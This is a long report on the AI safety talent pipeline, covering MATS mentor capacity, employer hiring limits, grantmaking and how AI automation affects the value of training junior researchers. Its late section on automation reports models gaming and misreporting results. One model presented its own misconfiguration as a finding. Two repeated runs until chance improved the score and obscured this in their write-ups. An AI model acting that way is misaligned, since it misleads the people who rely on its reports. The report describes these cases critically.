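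| Summer 2026 | 120 | 100 | 1.2 |

If fellows still got an average of three hours a week of mentoring, mentors would average under four hours a week in Summer 2026, less than half of what they did in Winter 2023–24. This suggests that MATS did not grow by giving each mentor more work.

The ratio of 1.2 fellows per mentor probably understates how many fellows a typical mentor supervises. In the large stream led by Anthropic researchers, each project has a primary mentor and may have several co-mentors, some of them just as involved. If two mentors supervise the same two fellows, the ratio is one fellow per mentor, but each mentor supervises two. Around the start of 2026, Kidd told The Cognitive Revolution that MATS had 50 or 60 mentors lined up for the summer. The final figure of 100 may include many co-mentors, or MATS may have recruited many more mentors later. With 55 mentors, the ratio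 would be 2.2, higher than the year before.

The average also doesn't show how unevenly MATS distributes fellows among mentors. Between Summer 2024 and Winter 2024–25, the average number of fellows per mentor fell from 2.3 to 2.0, but the median fellow went from sharing a mentor with one other fellow to sharing with two, because MATS had given more of its mentors three to five fellows. Part of the difference could come from counting, since MATS treated co-mentors as one mentor when it calculated the medians. Still, the most popular mentors may be as busy as before, while newer mentors lower the average.

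MATS's figures don't cover the time its mentors give to other programmes. Some Winter 2023–24 mentors said they would otherwise have mentored elsewhere, perhaps for the Astra Fellowship, so the programmes were already competing for the same people.

Across the whole field, supervision looks much scarcer. If 2,000 to 2,500 people finish research fellowships in 2026 and there are 600 to 1,200 technical safety researchers, there will be roughly two to four fellows a year for every researcher. If only a quarter of researchers mentor, each mentor would need to take seven to 17 fellows a year. The actual load is lighter, because academics outside the usual counts also mentor and some fellows work on policy. But MATS has the most prestige and probably gets the first choice of mentors. SPAR, which takes several times as many people, is hiring research managers because many of its mentors are less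 experienced. So the shortage probably means weaker or thinner supervision at the larger, less selective programmes, and hardly shows in MATS's own numbers.

### Applications are growing faster than the field

In *AI safety undervalues founders*, Kidd wrote that mentor applications to MATS were growing by a factor of 2.2 a year and fellow applications by 1.8, while the number of working AI safety researchers grew by only 1.25. Over three years, those rates would multiply mentor applications by 10.6, fellow applications by 5.8 and working researchers by about 2.0. Kidd concluded that the field was mainly constrained by a shortage of training programmes and of founders, who create the organisations that employ people.

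The growth factor of 2.2 for mentor applications fits the other evidence for that year. If MATS took 50 to 60 mentors for Winter 2026, an acceptance rate of 27% implies 185 to 220 applicants, 2.1 to 2.6 times the 87 of Winter 2024–25. Two months later, though, Kidd gave The Cognitive Revolution lower yearly growth factors, about 1.5 for mentors and 1.4 to 1.7 for fellows. Over three years, mentor applications would grow 3.4-fold at 1.5 a year, compared with 10.6-fold at 2.2. He may have been averaging over a longer period.

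The higher rate can't last. MATS had 115 mentor applicants for Summer 2025, and at that rate it would have about 1,220 for Summer 2028. The technical safety field had roughly 600 people worldwide in 2025. If it grew 25% a year, it would have about 1,170 by then, around 50 fewer than the number of mentor applicants.

The comparison probably overstates the gap, since the count behind the 25% misses hiring at existing organisations. Applications can also rise because a programme becomes better known, even if no more people are able to mentor. MATS opened its first public call for mentors around the end of 2025, which will have brought in people who would previously have waited for an invitation. The growth in applications shows that more researchers want to mentor, but it's much weaker evidence that the number of excellent mentors is growing as fast.

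That matters because MATS, which has grown from 15 to 175 fellows, plans to grow tenfold again, according to an episode of the podcast BlueDot Stories. At Summer 2025's ratio of 1.7 fellows per mentor place, 1,750 fellows a year would need about 1,030 mentor places, or about 340 in each of three cohorts. That is probably more people than applied to mentor any single cohort before 2026, let alone met the advisers' standards.

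### How fast can fellows become mentors?

The obvious way to get more mentors is to train them. Some former fellows have already returned as mentors. For example, Jesse Hoogland of Timaeus was a fellow in Winter 2022–23 and a mentor the following winter. A small model shows what determines how fast new mentors can be trained.

Suppose each mentor supervises *k* fellows a year, a share *p* of those fellows become mentors *d* years later, and a share *x* of existing mentors stop every year. The number of mentors *M* in the next year is then

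M(t + 1) = (1 − x) × M(t) + p × k × M(t + 1 − d)

The first term is the mentors who stay, and the second is the former fellows who start mentoring. The number of mentors grows in the long run only if *p* × *k* is larger than *x*, meaning that each mentor's fellows supply more new mentors in a year than the programme loses per mentor.

The table gives the long-run annual growth in the number of mentors. All the inputs are assumptions, and *p* and *x* are both 10%. For comparison, mentors in Winter 2023–24 thought that nine of the 56 fellows they assessed (16%) could found a research organisation within a year if they wanted to, and about 10% of MATS's earlier alumni have founded an organisation or team.

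| Fellows per mentor per year | 1-year delay | 2-year delay | 4-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10% | 8% | 7% |
| 4 | 30% | 23% | 16% |
| 6 | 50% | 35% | 23% |

The delay matters even more at the start. A new programme might begin with 100 mentors, no former fellows and four fellows per mentor each year. With a two-year delay, it would have 90 mentors after one year, because ten would have left and nobody would have replaced them. In the second year it would lose nine more but gain 40 from the first year's 400 fellows, bringing it to 121. After four years it would have 179, compared with 286 if the delay were one year and 106 if it were four.

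Most fellows can't realistically become mentors within a year of starting. A fellow who follows a 12-week programme with a 12-month extension is still a fellow after more than a year. Two years would be quick, and someone who does a doctorate first could take four or more. The longer extension may produce better mentors, but they become available later.

The assumption that only 10% of mentors stop each year may also be optimistic. MATS had 15 mentors in Summer 2023, and at most seven of them returned that winter, though others may have come back later. If 30% of mentors stopped each year, growth with four fellows per mentor and a two-year delay would fall from 23% to 7%.

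Giving each mentor more fellows speeds up growth in the number of mentors only if the fellows still learn enough to become mentors themselves. If going from four fellows to six cut the share who later mentor from 10% to 6.7%, the programme would produce as many new mentors as before, at a higher cost. If each mentor instead took 1.2 fellows, the Summer 2026 average, once a year, the fellows would get plenty of attention, but at these assumed rates the number of mentors would grow by only about 2% a year.

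MATS would need to grow 58% a year to become ten times larger within five years. The fastest rate in the table is 50%, which assumes six fellows per mentor and a one-year delay. With a two-year delay, the fastest is 35%. The model leaves out people who become mentors without having been fellows, such as academics and researchers at frontier labs. In Winter 2023–24, 16 of MATS's 23 mentors were new to the programme, and MATS had far too few experienced alumni at the time for most of them to have been its former fellows. For the next few years, MATS will probably have to find most of its additional mentors from outside its own alumni.

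## What limits how many fellows organisations can hire?

Employers mostly say that a shortage of senior staff limits their hiring. They can often raise money for more junior researchers but have too few people to supervise them, so they look for candidates who need little supervision. Headcount rules also limit some larger organisations, and many smaller ones struggle to find the managers and operations staff that a growing research team needs. It's less clear how badly this affects former fellows, because nobody has counted how many of them are looking for work.

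### What employers told MATS

The fullest account comes from MATS, where John Teichman interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in the last quarter of 2025. They worked at frontier labs, non-profits, for-profit safety companies, think tanks, government bodies and foundations, which MATS chose from its own knowledge of the field. Teichman did all the interviews and analysis alone, and reported general impressions without counting how many people held each view. Most of the interviews were about technical research, so the findings on governance come from fewer people.

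MATS was also asking for donations when it published the results, so it had a reason to stress how useful fellowships are to employers. This makes the complaints about fellowships more credible.

The interviewees reason that a senior researcher can guide only a few juniors before the guidance gets worse, however much money there is for salaries. Suppose a group has two senior researchers who can each supervise four juniors, and it already employs eight juniors. With a grant for five more salaries, it could hire one senior researcher and four juniors. If it can't find the senior researcher, it has no good way to spend the money.

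Groups in this position look for people who can choose their own questions and work alone from the start. A bad hire is a serious problem for them because the same few senior people have to deal with it. But it is hard to tell from job interviews and publication lists how someone works without guidance. Interviewees therefore gave most weight to having worked with a candidate themselves, or to a recommendation from a researcher they trusted. Ordinary academic references didn't help much, since "every professor says their students are brilliant".

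A fellowship provides this kind of evidence because the mentor watches the fellow work for months, and an employer who knows the mentor can ask what the fellow is like.

Figures in 80,000 Hours' *Half-year update* fit this account. The charity surveyed 91 organisations about its job board and got usable answers from 45. At those 45, about 21% of the top candidates had applied through the board. Some of the others will have come through headhunters or other advertisements, not personal recommendations.

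Employers also told Teichman that a three-month project is often too short to distinguish an independent researcher from someone who works well under close supervision. The 6-to-12-month extension should help, because MATS expects fellows to develop independent research during it. But MATS introduced the longer extension with the Summer 2025 cohort, so nobody could have finished it before the interviews. Employers may think better of fellowships once they have hired some fellows who completed it.

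Some employers instead suggested four-week placements purely for assessing candidates, which they thought would let them screen four or five times as many people. Cutting placements from 12 weeks to four would only triple the number, so they must have been assuming other savings too. Four weeks might be enough to see whether someone fits a particular team, but employers would find it even harder to judge independence, and the candidate would learn less.

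Another suggestion was for mentors to give every fellow a standard evaluation at the end of the fellowship, covering research taste, speed, communication and independence. Mentors don't all use rating scales the same way, so employers would probably need to see how each mentor had rated other fellows to make much use of a score.

Teichman heard about larger, well-established organisations that clearly had room for more people but couldn't hire them because of internal rules for allocating posts. Adding senior researchers to supervise fellows wouldn't remove that limit.

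Frontier labs also separate safety research from building safety measures into their products. They rely heavily on engineers they already employ for the product work, because it requires senior engineering skills and knowledge of systems that outsiders can't study. A lab could therefore add a lot of safety staff without creating many openings for fellows.

### How many jobs are open to fellows?

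*What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI* found that 1,571 of those postings called for research skills, or about 520 a year. Between 2,000 and 2,500 people are expected to finish research fellowships in 2026, so on these figures there are four or five fellows for every research vacancy. The ratio falls to between two and four if a quarter to half of the fellows are part-time, remote participants who aren't looking for a job yet.

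This comparison is only rough, because organisations fill many jobs without advertising and one advertisement can lead to several hires. The 520 is also a three-year average, and the 2026 figure is probably higher. 80,000 Hours' *Understanding trends in our AI job postings* describes a rise through 2023, a plateau in 2024 and a record month in January 2025. On the other hand, fellows compete for these jobs with people who have doctorates or years of experience. Fellows who want research jobs probably can't all get one within a year.

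Few advertised AI safety jobs are explicitly for beginners. AIS Hiring Snapshot's *The entry-level cliff in AI safety hiring* (2026) examined 69 vacancies taken directly from the hiring systems of eight AI safety organisations on 17 June 2026. Only 6% (about four jobs) had a title such as "junior" or "fellow" or asked for no more than two years' experience, while 46% had explicitly senior titles, such as director or chief of staff. The share for beginners was similar at Anthropic, which was counted separately because most of its vacancies aren't safety jobs.

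The 6% figure probably makes the market look worse for fellows than it is. About 33 jobs fell into neither group, and most of their titles didn't indicate seniority. A job advertised as "research engineer" might suit someone who has just finished a MATS extension. Only 11 of the 69 advertisements gave a minimum number of years, and the median among those was four. Eight organisations is also a small sample, and many employers don't publish their vacancies in a form that a program can collect.

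Frontier labs have more openings than the best-known safety non-profits. The 80,000 Hours employer list has 39 safety, policy and security vacancies at Anthropic and 28 each at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, 95 in total. It has 17 at FAR.AI, 11 at Apollo Research and five at Redwood Research. Many of the lab jobs won't suit research fellows, though. Over the three years of job-board data, 49% of vacancies at AI labs called for information security skills and 37% for research skills. If the current vacancies are similar, about 35 of the 95 involve research.

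Five vacancies is a small number for Redwood, whose recommended grant comes to at least $35 million a year. The list is undated, so Redwood may have opened more since, and some of the grant will go on compute and pay. But a small number of vacancies is what one would expect if an organisation had plenty of money and limited capacity to supervise new staff.

Employers also get far more applications than they can use, yet some jobs stay empty for months. *New talent is coming to AI safety* draws on interviews with seven organisation leaders and recruitment specialists, as well as professionals trying to enter the field. Hiring managers described getting hundreds of applications for a single job, and one organisation received 670 for a special projects role. One manager routinely found at least 20 people per round who looked ready to advance.

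Part of the explanation is that applications have become a poor guide to who can do the job, so a manager with 20 promising CVs may have fewer than 20 suitable candidates. Recruiters described CVs tailored so precisely to the job that they couldn't be genuine, and applicants who couldn't discuss the experience they had listed. One organisation found that candidates with impressive operations experience did surprisingly badly in work trials, while someone with a less obvious background did very well.

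Employers are also very cautious, and some said they would rather leave a job empty than risk hiring the wrong person. Someone who had worked in regulated financial services replied that firms there accept an occasional bad hire as normal and see an unfilled job as the bigger risk. AI safety organisations believe they have little time, so they should take the risk of unfilled jobs seriously. But a research group with two senior people can't move a struggling employee to another manager, as a bank usually can. Caution makes more sense when supervision is scarce, but it hardly explains an eight-month hiring process.

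Most vacancies don't stay open that long, at least at companies. On a job board that tracks evaluation, alignment and related work at 94 companies, the median vacancy closed after 46 days, or 41 for alignment and interpretability. A quarter were still open after 110 days. These figures show when a listing disappeared, which usually but not always means somebody got the job.

### Is there a queue?

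If more fellows finish than employers can hire, some should be waiting for jobs, perhaps in a second fellowship. About one in nine of the fellows traced on LinkedIn went on to a second programme, but this doesn't show that they were waiting for jobs. A fellow might do a second programme because no employer made an offer, or because they want to move from technical work to policy. If the share doing so rose over several years, that would be better evidence of a shortage of jobs, especially if those fellows had applied for jobs first.

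Long extensions are just as hard to interpret. About three-quarters of MATS fellows stay on, but many would probably do so even if jobs were plentiful, because they have a project to finish and a mentor they like. Extensions also delay fellows' job searches. A cohort that finished in August 2026 may not enter the job market in large numbers until well into 2027, so a shortage of jobs could go unnoticed for a year.

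MATS's new residency is weak evidence that some people are waiting for jobs. Each year it offers up to 30 experienced researchers 6 to 24 months of support, and one of its tracks is partly for "MATS alumni temporarily unable to join a frontier lab". That could include people with visa problems as well as people the labs have no post for. MATS could learn much more by asking fellows who apply for an extension whether they have looked for a job and whether they would leave for one.

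### Managers and operations staff

In a small group without operations staff, senior researchers run payroll, sign contracts, organise hiring and manage people themselves. If this work took up half the week of a researcher who could otherwise supervise four people, they would supervise only two. An operations lead who took it over would make room for two more researchers. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* similarly argues that a good head of operations may allow an organisation to hire several more people.

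These jobs are hard to fill, though organisations can usually hire an accountant or a lawyer from outside the field. A programme manager or chief of staff has to judge which projects matter, and most employers want someone who already knows AI safety. According to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, employers usually have to choose between committed juniors and experienced people who don't share the mission. When 80,000 Hours asked 38 leaders in 2025 what kinds of people were hardest to find, their answers included great chiefs of staff.

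Employers disagree about how much an outsider needs to know about AI safety. *New talent is coming to AI safety* followed a round of eight interviews by the same team, in which several people thought an experienced manager could learn enough about the field in weeks, whereas professional judgement takes years to develop. One organisation had hired a senior person with no AI safety background to deal with outside institutions, and was delighted with the result. A field-builder who read the findings doubted that this would work without a lot of individual mentoring. The interviewees were split on how much research managers in particular need to know.

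The shortage also differs between employers. The leader of a small, established research organisation said operations hiring wasn't among their main problems, because someone had recommended a good candidate. Elsewhere, researchers had become managers out of a sense of duty. When researchers fill management posts and do less research, a field can be short of managers without having many vacancies.

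### Founders and grantmakers

New organisations create jobs that existing ones can't. Kidd argues that AI safety has too few founders partly because it gives researchers more status, pay and access to advisers than founders. In most technology companies, by contrast, founders have the highest status. Kidd also thinks funders have sometimes held back young organisations, which makes starting one less attractive.

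The evidence for a shortage of founders is thin. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* found only anecdotes and general reasoning, and no incubator had published figures on whether it lacked good applicants. Its guess is that at most a few dozen AI safety organisations start each year, and that perhaps only a few of them achieve much. There could be enough willing founders but too little support for them.

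New organisations also need senior people to supervise fellows. When a supervisor leaves a research group to start one, the field at first has the same number of supervisors, spread across more organisations. The field gains if the founder attracts senior people from outside it or gives former fellows the chance to become supervisors sooner. It also gains if headcount rules had stopped the founder's previous organisation from growing.

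Grantmakers, who find and assess projects for donors, are scarcer still. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* cites an estimate of 30 to 60 working on AI safety worldwide. Jake Mendel wrote in *Three positive updates I made about technical grantmaking at Coefficient Giving* (2025) that the funder's technical safety team would make over $140 million in grants that year, up from $40 million the year before. Three people were investigating those grants, which is about $47 million per investigator. The team had tripled in size and its grants had grown at about the same rate, while Mendel thought their quality had stayed about the same.

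Much of the work is getting people to propose something better. One researcher asked Mendel for $10,000 for an experiment. After several conversations, Mendel gave that researcher and a colleague $1 million to try something much more ambitious. They later founded Theorem, a company that works on mathematically checking software, and told Mendel they would have been very unlikely to aim so high otherwise.

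Few people want these jobs. Mendel was the last candidate under consideration when the offer came. The team looks for people who could succeed as researchers, and most of them would rather do research. It planned to lower its standards slightly but feared that lowering them a lot would do long-term harm. In May 2026 Coefficient Giving extended another application deadline because too few people had applied. It said that a new AI grantmaker would probably direct more than $30 million in their first year. At $300,000 per person, roughly what Epoch AI spends, $30 million would pay for 100 people for a year.

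A commenter who sometimes allocates money for the Survival and Flourishing Fund found this hard to believe. The fund temporarily hires people to spend a month or two finding good organisations to give millions of dollars to. The commenter said five named organisations, including Apollo and MATS, could use another $10 million, and asked why Coefficient Giving didn't fund them.

Coefficient Giving replied that some organisations want other donors, some would spend the extra money on less valuable things, and some were waiting for a grantmaker to have time for them. It also planned to put much of its new staff's time into designing projects and finding founders, which takes longer than assessing an application, so the shortage of grantmakers affects new projects more than established ones. Coefficient Giving has the same problem as the organisations it funds. It said it could take on only so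 many early-career grantmakers before it needed more experienced managers.

More grants won't create many jobs for fellows at a group that has money but no spare supervisors, though they could at a group that is short of money or doesn't exist yet. Mendel has met junior people who had just found jobs at organisations funded to grow, so the route works for some.

### Policy specialists

The leaders 80,000 Hours surveyed also had trouble finding people with policy experience, Mandarin speakers, and European citizens who know about AI. Teichman's interviewees said many policy candidates are strong technically but don't know which government agencies exist, how Congress differs from the executive branch, or how officials make a rule. These candidates may also find it hard to work with people they disagree with or to accept a partial win. Interviewees thought people learn these things by working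 in government, and recommended placing fellows in congressional offices, agencies and think tanks instead of having them write policy papers alone.

This shortage may be easier to fix than the shortage of senior researchers. The leaders in the 80,000 Hours survey thought one to three years of policy experience was plenty, and several said a short course or fellowship could then give someone enough knowledge of AI to be hired. Research training is useful for these people too, since 414 of the 890 policy vacancies in the job-board data also called for research skills.

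Evidence on policy organisations is thin, because hardly anyone has published what they need. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* is less sure about policy than about any other part of the job market, and its most detailed public source on policy dates from 2023. But governance programmes are among the fellowships that left places unfilled, which suggests a lack of suitable candidates, or at least of candidates the programmes could recognise as suitable.

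### Do programmes train too many researchers?

Critics say the fellowships have made research the only obvious way into AI safety. A student can see how to get from an introductory course to SPAR, then MATS, then a research job. There is no equivalent path for someone who would be better at management, so that person may spend years becoming a mediocre researcher. Research fellowships also help their alumni get other kinds of jobs, so organisations end up with managers whose main skill is research.

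The job-board data partly support this. *What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI* includes 349 leadership vacancies, of which 52% were tagged with management skills, 36% with operations and only 9% with research. The tags list only the most important skills, so some jobs without a research tag must also require an understanding of research. Still, someone who wants to lead an AI safety organisation will probably benefit more from managing a team than from writing another paper.

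Kairos made the strongest version of this case in April 2026, drawing on two years of running talent programmes and on conversations with about 30 senior leaders. It counted around 20 research fellowships but only about seven programmes for everyone else, which together train around 300 people a year. It had heard that research vacancies often attract dozens of qualified applicants, while other vacancies attract hundreds of applicants, of whom only zero to five meet the basic requirements. Kairos thought the field now gained less from each additional researcher, especially outside the top 10%.

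Kairos claimed that generalists are harder to find than researchers, not that they are more valuable. It was announcing a programme for generalists at the time, so it had an interest in making that claim. Its figures give the claim mixed support. It put the current workforce at a few thousand researchers and a few hundred people in other roles, which is probably as skewed towards research as the training is. The mismatch is clearer in the vacancies, where there were only two or three research jobs for every operations job. If organisations want to hire at that ratio, the programmes are training too few operations staff.

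The new programme was the Generator Residency, which Kairos runs with Constellation. They planned to bring 15 to 30 people to Berkeley from 15 June to 28 August 2026 and give each $6,000 a month and free housing. Residents spent the first few weeks developing ideas, then carried out projects such as running a conference, building a recruitment system for small organisations or setting up a fund for researchers' computing costs. Some could continue for another three months. Kairos hoped most of those looking for work would have full-time jobs within a year of finishing, so the results won't be known until summer 2027.

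MATS's *Founding and Field-Building* says that high-impact organisations are "increasingly bottlenecked by management and scaling", and that the field has more promising ideas than people to lead them. MATS opened its own track for founders and field-builders in autumn 2026. It first ran from 28 September to 4 December, according to *MATS Autumn 2026 Fellowship*, and MATS is offering it again in winter.

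The track accepts people whom a research fellowship would probably turn down. One mentor wanted candidates who had helped a start-up grow, spent five years at a top consultancy or led a training programme. In another stream, fellows have one or two weeks to decide what to build and the rest of the programme to build it. Halcyon, which invests in safety companies, planned to have some of its fellows go through thousands of people in its contacts database and match them with organisations that need staff. A few people who are good at this matching could help unemployed fellows more than another research programme would.

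MATS has some reason to think it can produce founders, since *MATS Winter 2027 applications are now open* reports that MATS alumni have started more than 30 new initiatives. But those alumni came through research streams. People who set out to found something in ten weeks may not be as successful as researchers who started an organisation because their work needed one.

There is also a good argument for continuing to train researchers first. In 2025 a critic of the existing programmes compared two imaginary candidates for a management job: a MATS alumnus who had moved up through research, and someone with a business degree and management experience at a technology company. The critic thought employers unfairly favoured the first. Someone with long hiring experience replied that they would also choose the MATS alumnus, because they could teach a researcher to manage people adequately but couldn't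 teach the other candidate enough technical judgement to set priorities. This persuaded the critic. The argument is strongest for managers of researchers and much weaker for a head of operations.

Kidd wants many more founders, but he also thinks AI safety has useful work for many more researchers, in subjects including AI control, interpretability, governance and the safety of openly released models. If good ideas were the main shortage, he would fund a wide range of unusual ones and expect a few to succeed. AI safety employers still ask for research skills more often than any others, and Teichman found strong demand for people who can run experiments on an existing research agenda.

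Kidd is probably right that there is enough work, but a fellow who wants to work on AI control also needs either an organisation that can pay and supervise them, or a grant and the ability to work alone. Until more organisations can take fellows on, many fellows will have to be able to work alone, and employers say this ability is the hardest thing to judge after three months.

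## Does training junior researchers still pay as AI takes over junior work?

Training junior researchers is probably still worthwhile if they will soon be able to choose good questions and check results. The case for training people mainly to run other people's experiments is getting weaker. A donor needs to know how long newcomers take to become useful, and whether the field will still need people for the work they trained for by then.

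### How soon do newcomers become useful?

When Kairos started in 2024, it expected its most promising participants to take one to three years to have an impact. It worried that this would be too late if powerful AI arrived soon, and considered redirecting much of its effort. Kairos now estimates that they take five to nine months, which has made it more eager to support early-career people.

The new estimate covers only the people Kairos considers most promising, perhaps the top 10% of participants in SPAR and the top 30% in Pathfinder, its programme for university group organisers. Kairos made the estimate itself and hasn't published the data behind it.

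Kairos mainly credits a stronger sense of urgency, not better teaching or AI tools. More people now drop out of university to work on AI safety, or leave well-paid jobs to retrain quickly. The estimate may therefore reflect how soon people switch to full-time work more than how fast they learn to do research. Someone who leaves a degree early may still need a lot of supervision.

MATS fellows usually take longer to reach the job market. The Winter 2027 cohort runs from 19 January to 10 April 2027, and most of its fellows will probably stay for a 6-to-12-month extension. Those who stay would finish between about October 2027 and April 2028, though many will have produced useful research before then.

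### What employers expected

In late 2025, employers told MATS they expected to need fewer people for junior technical work within two to five years, which means between late 2027 and late 2030. The Winter 2027 fellows would be looking for jobs near the start of that period.

At the time, technical organisations still mostly wanted Iterators, who run experiments on an existing agenda. But most expected Connectors, who create new agendas, to become more valuable within two years. Teichman, who did the interviews, added in a comment that the labs admitted AI would largely replace Iterators' skills in a few years. They were starting to look for Iterators who could also set an agenda, or at least had "extreme research taste". Research taste is the ability to pick promising questions, scope them and decide what to drop without constant guidance.

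Employers had also noticed that AI tools helped senior engineers much more than junior ones. Senior engineers could tell when a model had written badly designed code and explain how to fix it. Junior engineers often accepted such code, and someone had to rewrite it later.

That gap may not last. According to BeInCrypto's *Anthropic Admits AI Is Learning to Build Better AI Faster Than Expected*, Anthropic judged Claude's code somewhat worse than its employees' code in late 2025 and about equal by mid-2026, and expected it to be better within the year. Spotting bad code will be a less valuable skill if models stop writing it.

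The employers' forecast could be wrong. When a reader asked how well MATS's similar 2024 report had held up, Teichman said MATS hadn't formally checked, but thought the report's main categories were still sound.

The value of training junior researchers depends heavily on how long it takes and how soon AI takes over their work. Suppose someone starts training in January 2027 for work that AI takes over at the end of that year. If they become useful in seven months, they contribute for five months, but if they need two years, they never contribute. If AI takes over the work at the end of 2030 instead, the fast learner contributes for almost three and a half years and the slow one for two. In practice, demand would fall gradually and people would learn new skills, but a slow training programme is still a riskier investment than a fast one.

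### How far automation had gone by late 2026

Anthropic estimates, from ratings by its own models, that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents this as one of several measures that would let outsiders follow how much of AI development AI does. According to KSL's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, a Reuters report, the share was 1% in March. Claude also worked with people on more than 90% of the research but wasn't fully autonomous in any of it, so the 26% doesn't mean that Anthropic could do without a quarter of its researchers.

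AI now carries out some safety research too. In a sample week in July, safety accounted for about 6% of the computing power that Anthropic used for AI research, and 12% of the computing power used for research carried out by AI.

OpenAI's figures cover tasks closer in scale to a fellow's daily work. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI's agents complete 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. The agents still failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference, the process of running a trained model.

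Some traditional first projects, such as reproducing a paper, have already lost much of their value as work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a benchmark that tested whether models could reproduce research results. Models succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had essentially solved the benchmark 15 months later. Newcomers can still learn from reproducing a paper, but a mentor who only needs the result can use a model instead.

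Models did worse on more open-ended work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a pilot experiment in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra set too low a limit on how much text the tested models could produce, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. GPT-6 Astra then reported these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. A good supervisor would have told a fellow with this result to check the settings before reporting it.

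Hong and colleagues dropped a basic chart-making task from the test because Anthropic's Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first attempt. Epoch now partly automates that step.

Checking results may be the best reason to keep people involved for now. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) gave Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours of GPU time each to invent a better method for training a model after its initial training. They measured success against a method from a recent paper that neither model had seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved at most 15% of that method's gains after an adjustment for its slower training, and Fable 5 achieved none.

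Both models also repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score. Fable 5's write-up mentioned this only in passing, and GPT-5.6 Sol's left it out. Owen and Bye had to check every result themselves. The developers' newer, stronger models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, also fell short of the published method, even though the paper was probably in their training data.

These weaknesses are mostly failures of the judgement that employers want from people, but models' judgement is improving too. Anthropic took research sessions in which someone was about to take a wrong turn and asked models what to do next. Its Mythos Preview model chose a better step than the researcher 64% of the time, up from 51% for Opus 4.5 in November 2025. This doesn't mean the model has better judgement than Anthropic's researchers overall, because Anthropic picked moments when people had gone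 wrong. Anthropic also said that Claude hadn't yet shown the taste to judge which problems matter most.

The gap may not stay open for long. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. A programme whose fellows will finish in 2028 can't rely much on what models failed to do in 2026.

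### Could AI make each fellow more valuable?

The opposing view is that a fellow can now do the work of a small team by having AI agents write the code, run several experiments at once and draft the charts. The Decoder describes an extreme scenario from Anthropic in which companies of 100 people do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000.

The gain depends on how much of a project AI can speed up. If AI makes a share *a* of the work *s* times faster and leaves the rest unchanged, the whole project becomes faster by a factor of

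1 / ((1 − a) + a / s)

This is Amdahl's law, which engineers use to work out the benefit of speeding up part of a computation. Suppose AI does 70% of a project ten times faster, while the fellow takes as long as before on the other 30%, which is choosing the question and checking the results. The whole project would go 1 / (0.3 + 0.07) = 2.7 times faster. Even if AI did its 70% instantly, the project would go only 3.3 times faster. On these invented numbers, one fellow could do the work of about three, far fewer than 100.

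The actual productivity gains from AI are uncertain. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* casts doubt on Anthropic's claims. Its author guesses that AI would need to make people work about five times faster to double the overall pace of AI progress. Safety research could face similar limits, since experiments still need computing power and time to run.

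A more productive fellow also isn't necessarily worth more to a mentor, who can use the same agents and may prefer directing them to supervising a beginner. Training will be worthwhile in the short run only if the fellow and the agents together achieve more than the mentor could by spending the supervision hours directing agents instead. A fellow who notices that 22% of the runs failed because of a bad setting meets this condition, while one who copies the agent's conclusion into a paper makes the mentor's job harder.

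Fellows are cheap compared with the heaviest use of agents. Udinmwen reports that some AI researchers' coding agents cost as much as $23,000 a day in compute. A technical fellow in MATS's winter cohort will cost at most $22,400 a month in stipend and compute. A fellow who keeps expensive agents from spending even a day or two on a bad idea could justify much of that cost.

AI could also save mentors time. Many fellows get only an hour or two a week with a mentor. If they ask a model about error messages and unfamiliar methods when they get stuck, they could use that time to discuss whether the project is worth doing. But a fellow who runs five times as many experiments also gives the mentor more results to check. At Anthropic, human code review has already become the bottleneck, according to The Decoder. AI will probably change what mentors do more than it reduces the need for them.

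### How will people learn research taste?

Junior researchers have usually learned research taste by carrying out ideas that came partly from someone more senior, as two fellows did with *Thought Anchors*. If AI agents take over most of the engineering, future fellows will have fewer chances to see for themselves why an experiment failed.

Some of that experience is easy to give up. Spending three days fixing a software installation probably teaches little about which questions are important. But working out why a result looks too good teaches a researcher which results to distrust. Someone who has lost a week to a badly chosen text limit will probably check the limit next time.

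AI could also help people develop taste faster. A fellow who can test an idea in a day instead of a week will see more ideas fail and can compare more predictions with results. But this works only if the fellow makes predictions and examines the results. The junior engineers in MATS's interviews who accepted whatever the model wrote would get through more projects without learning much from them.

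Nobody seems to have tested which effect is larger. MATS could find out by having some fellows do their first few weeks without agents, then comparing how well both groups spot flaws in new experiments at the end.

Employers also have less reason to teach these skills as AI improves. An organisation that uses agents instead of hiring juniors saves time and money now, but the field will have fewer experienced researchers later. An employer that trains juniors may lose them to a competitor, but a donor benefits wherever they end up working. A fall in employers' demand for juniors could therefore strengthen the case for donor-funded training, provided fellows develop good judgement before AI does. If a fellow needs four years to become a good senior researcher and models reach that level in two, the donor will have paid for training that finishes too late.

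### What the programmes have changed

MATS has moved towards selecting for judgement, and its Winter 2027 selection process uses tests of reasoning and research taste. It also welcomes technical researchers with no machine-learning experience if they can show strong reasoning and research potential. That makes sense if models can write much of the code, although MATS hasn't given this as its reason. Kidd has suggested that mentors may again put more weight on understanding AI safety strategy as AI replaces or assists Iterators.

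Compute budgets have changed even more. In Summer 2026 a MATS fellow's compute budget was smaller than the stipend, but in Winter 2027 the limit for technical fellows will be two and a half times the stipend. The Summer 2027 budget works out at about $9,000 a month, which is below the winter limit but roughly twice the Summer 2026 level. SPAR has also stopped trying to keep compute costs low. Fellows can use the extra compute to run larger experiments as well as more agents, so the increases don't show how much work they are handing over to AI.

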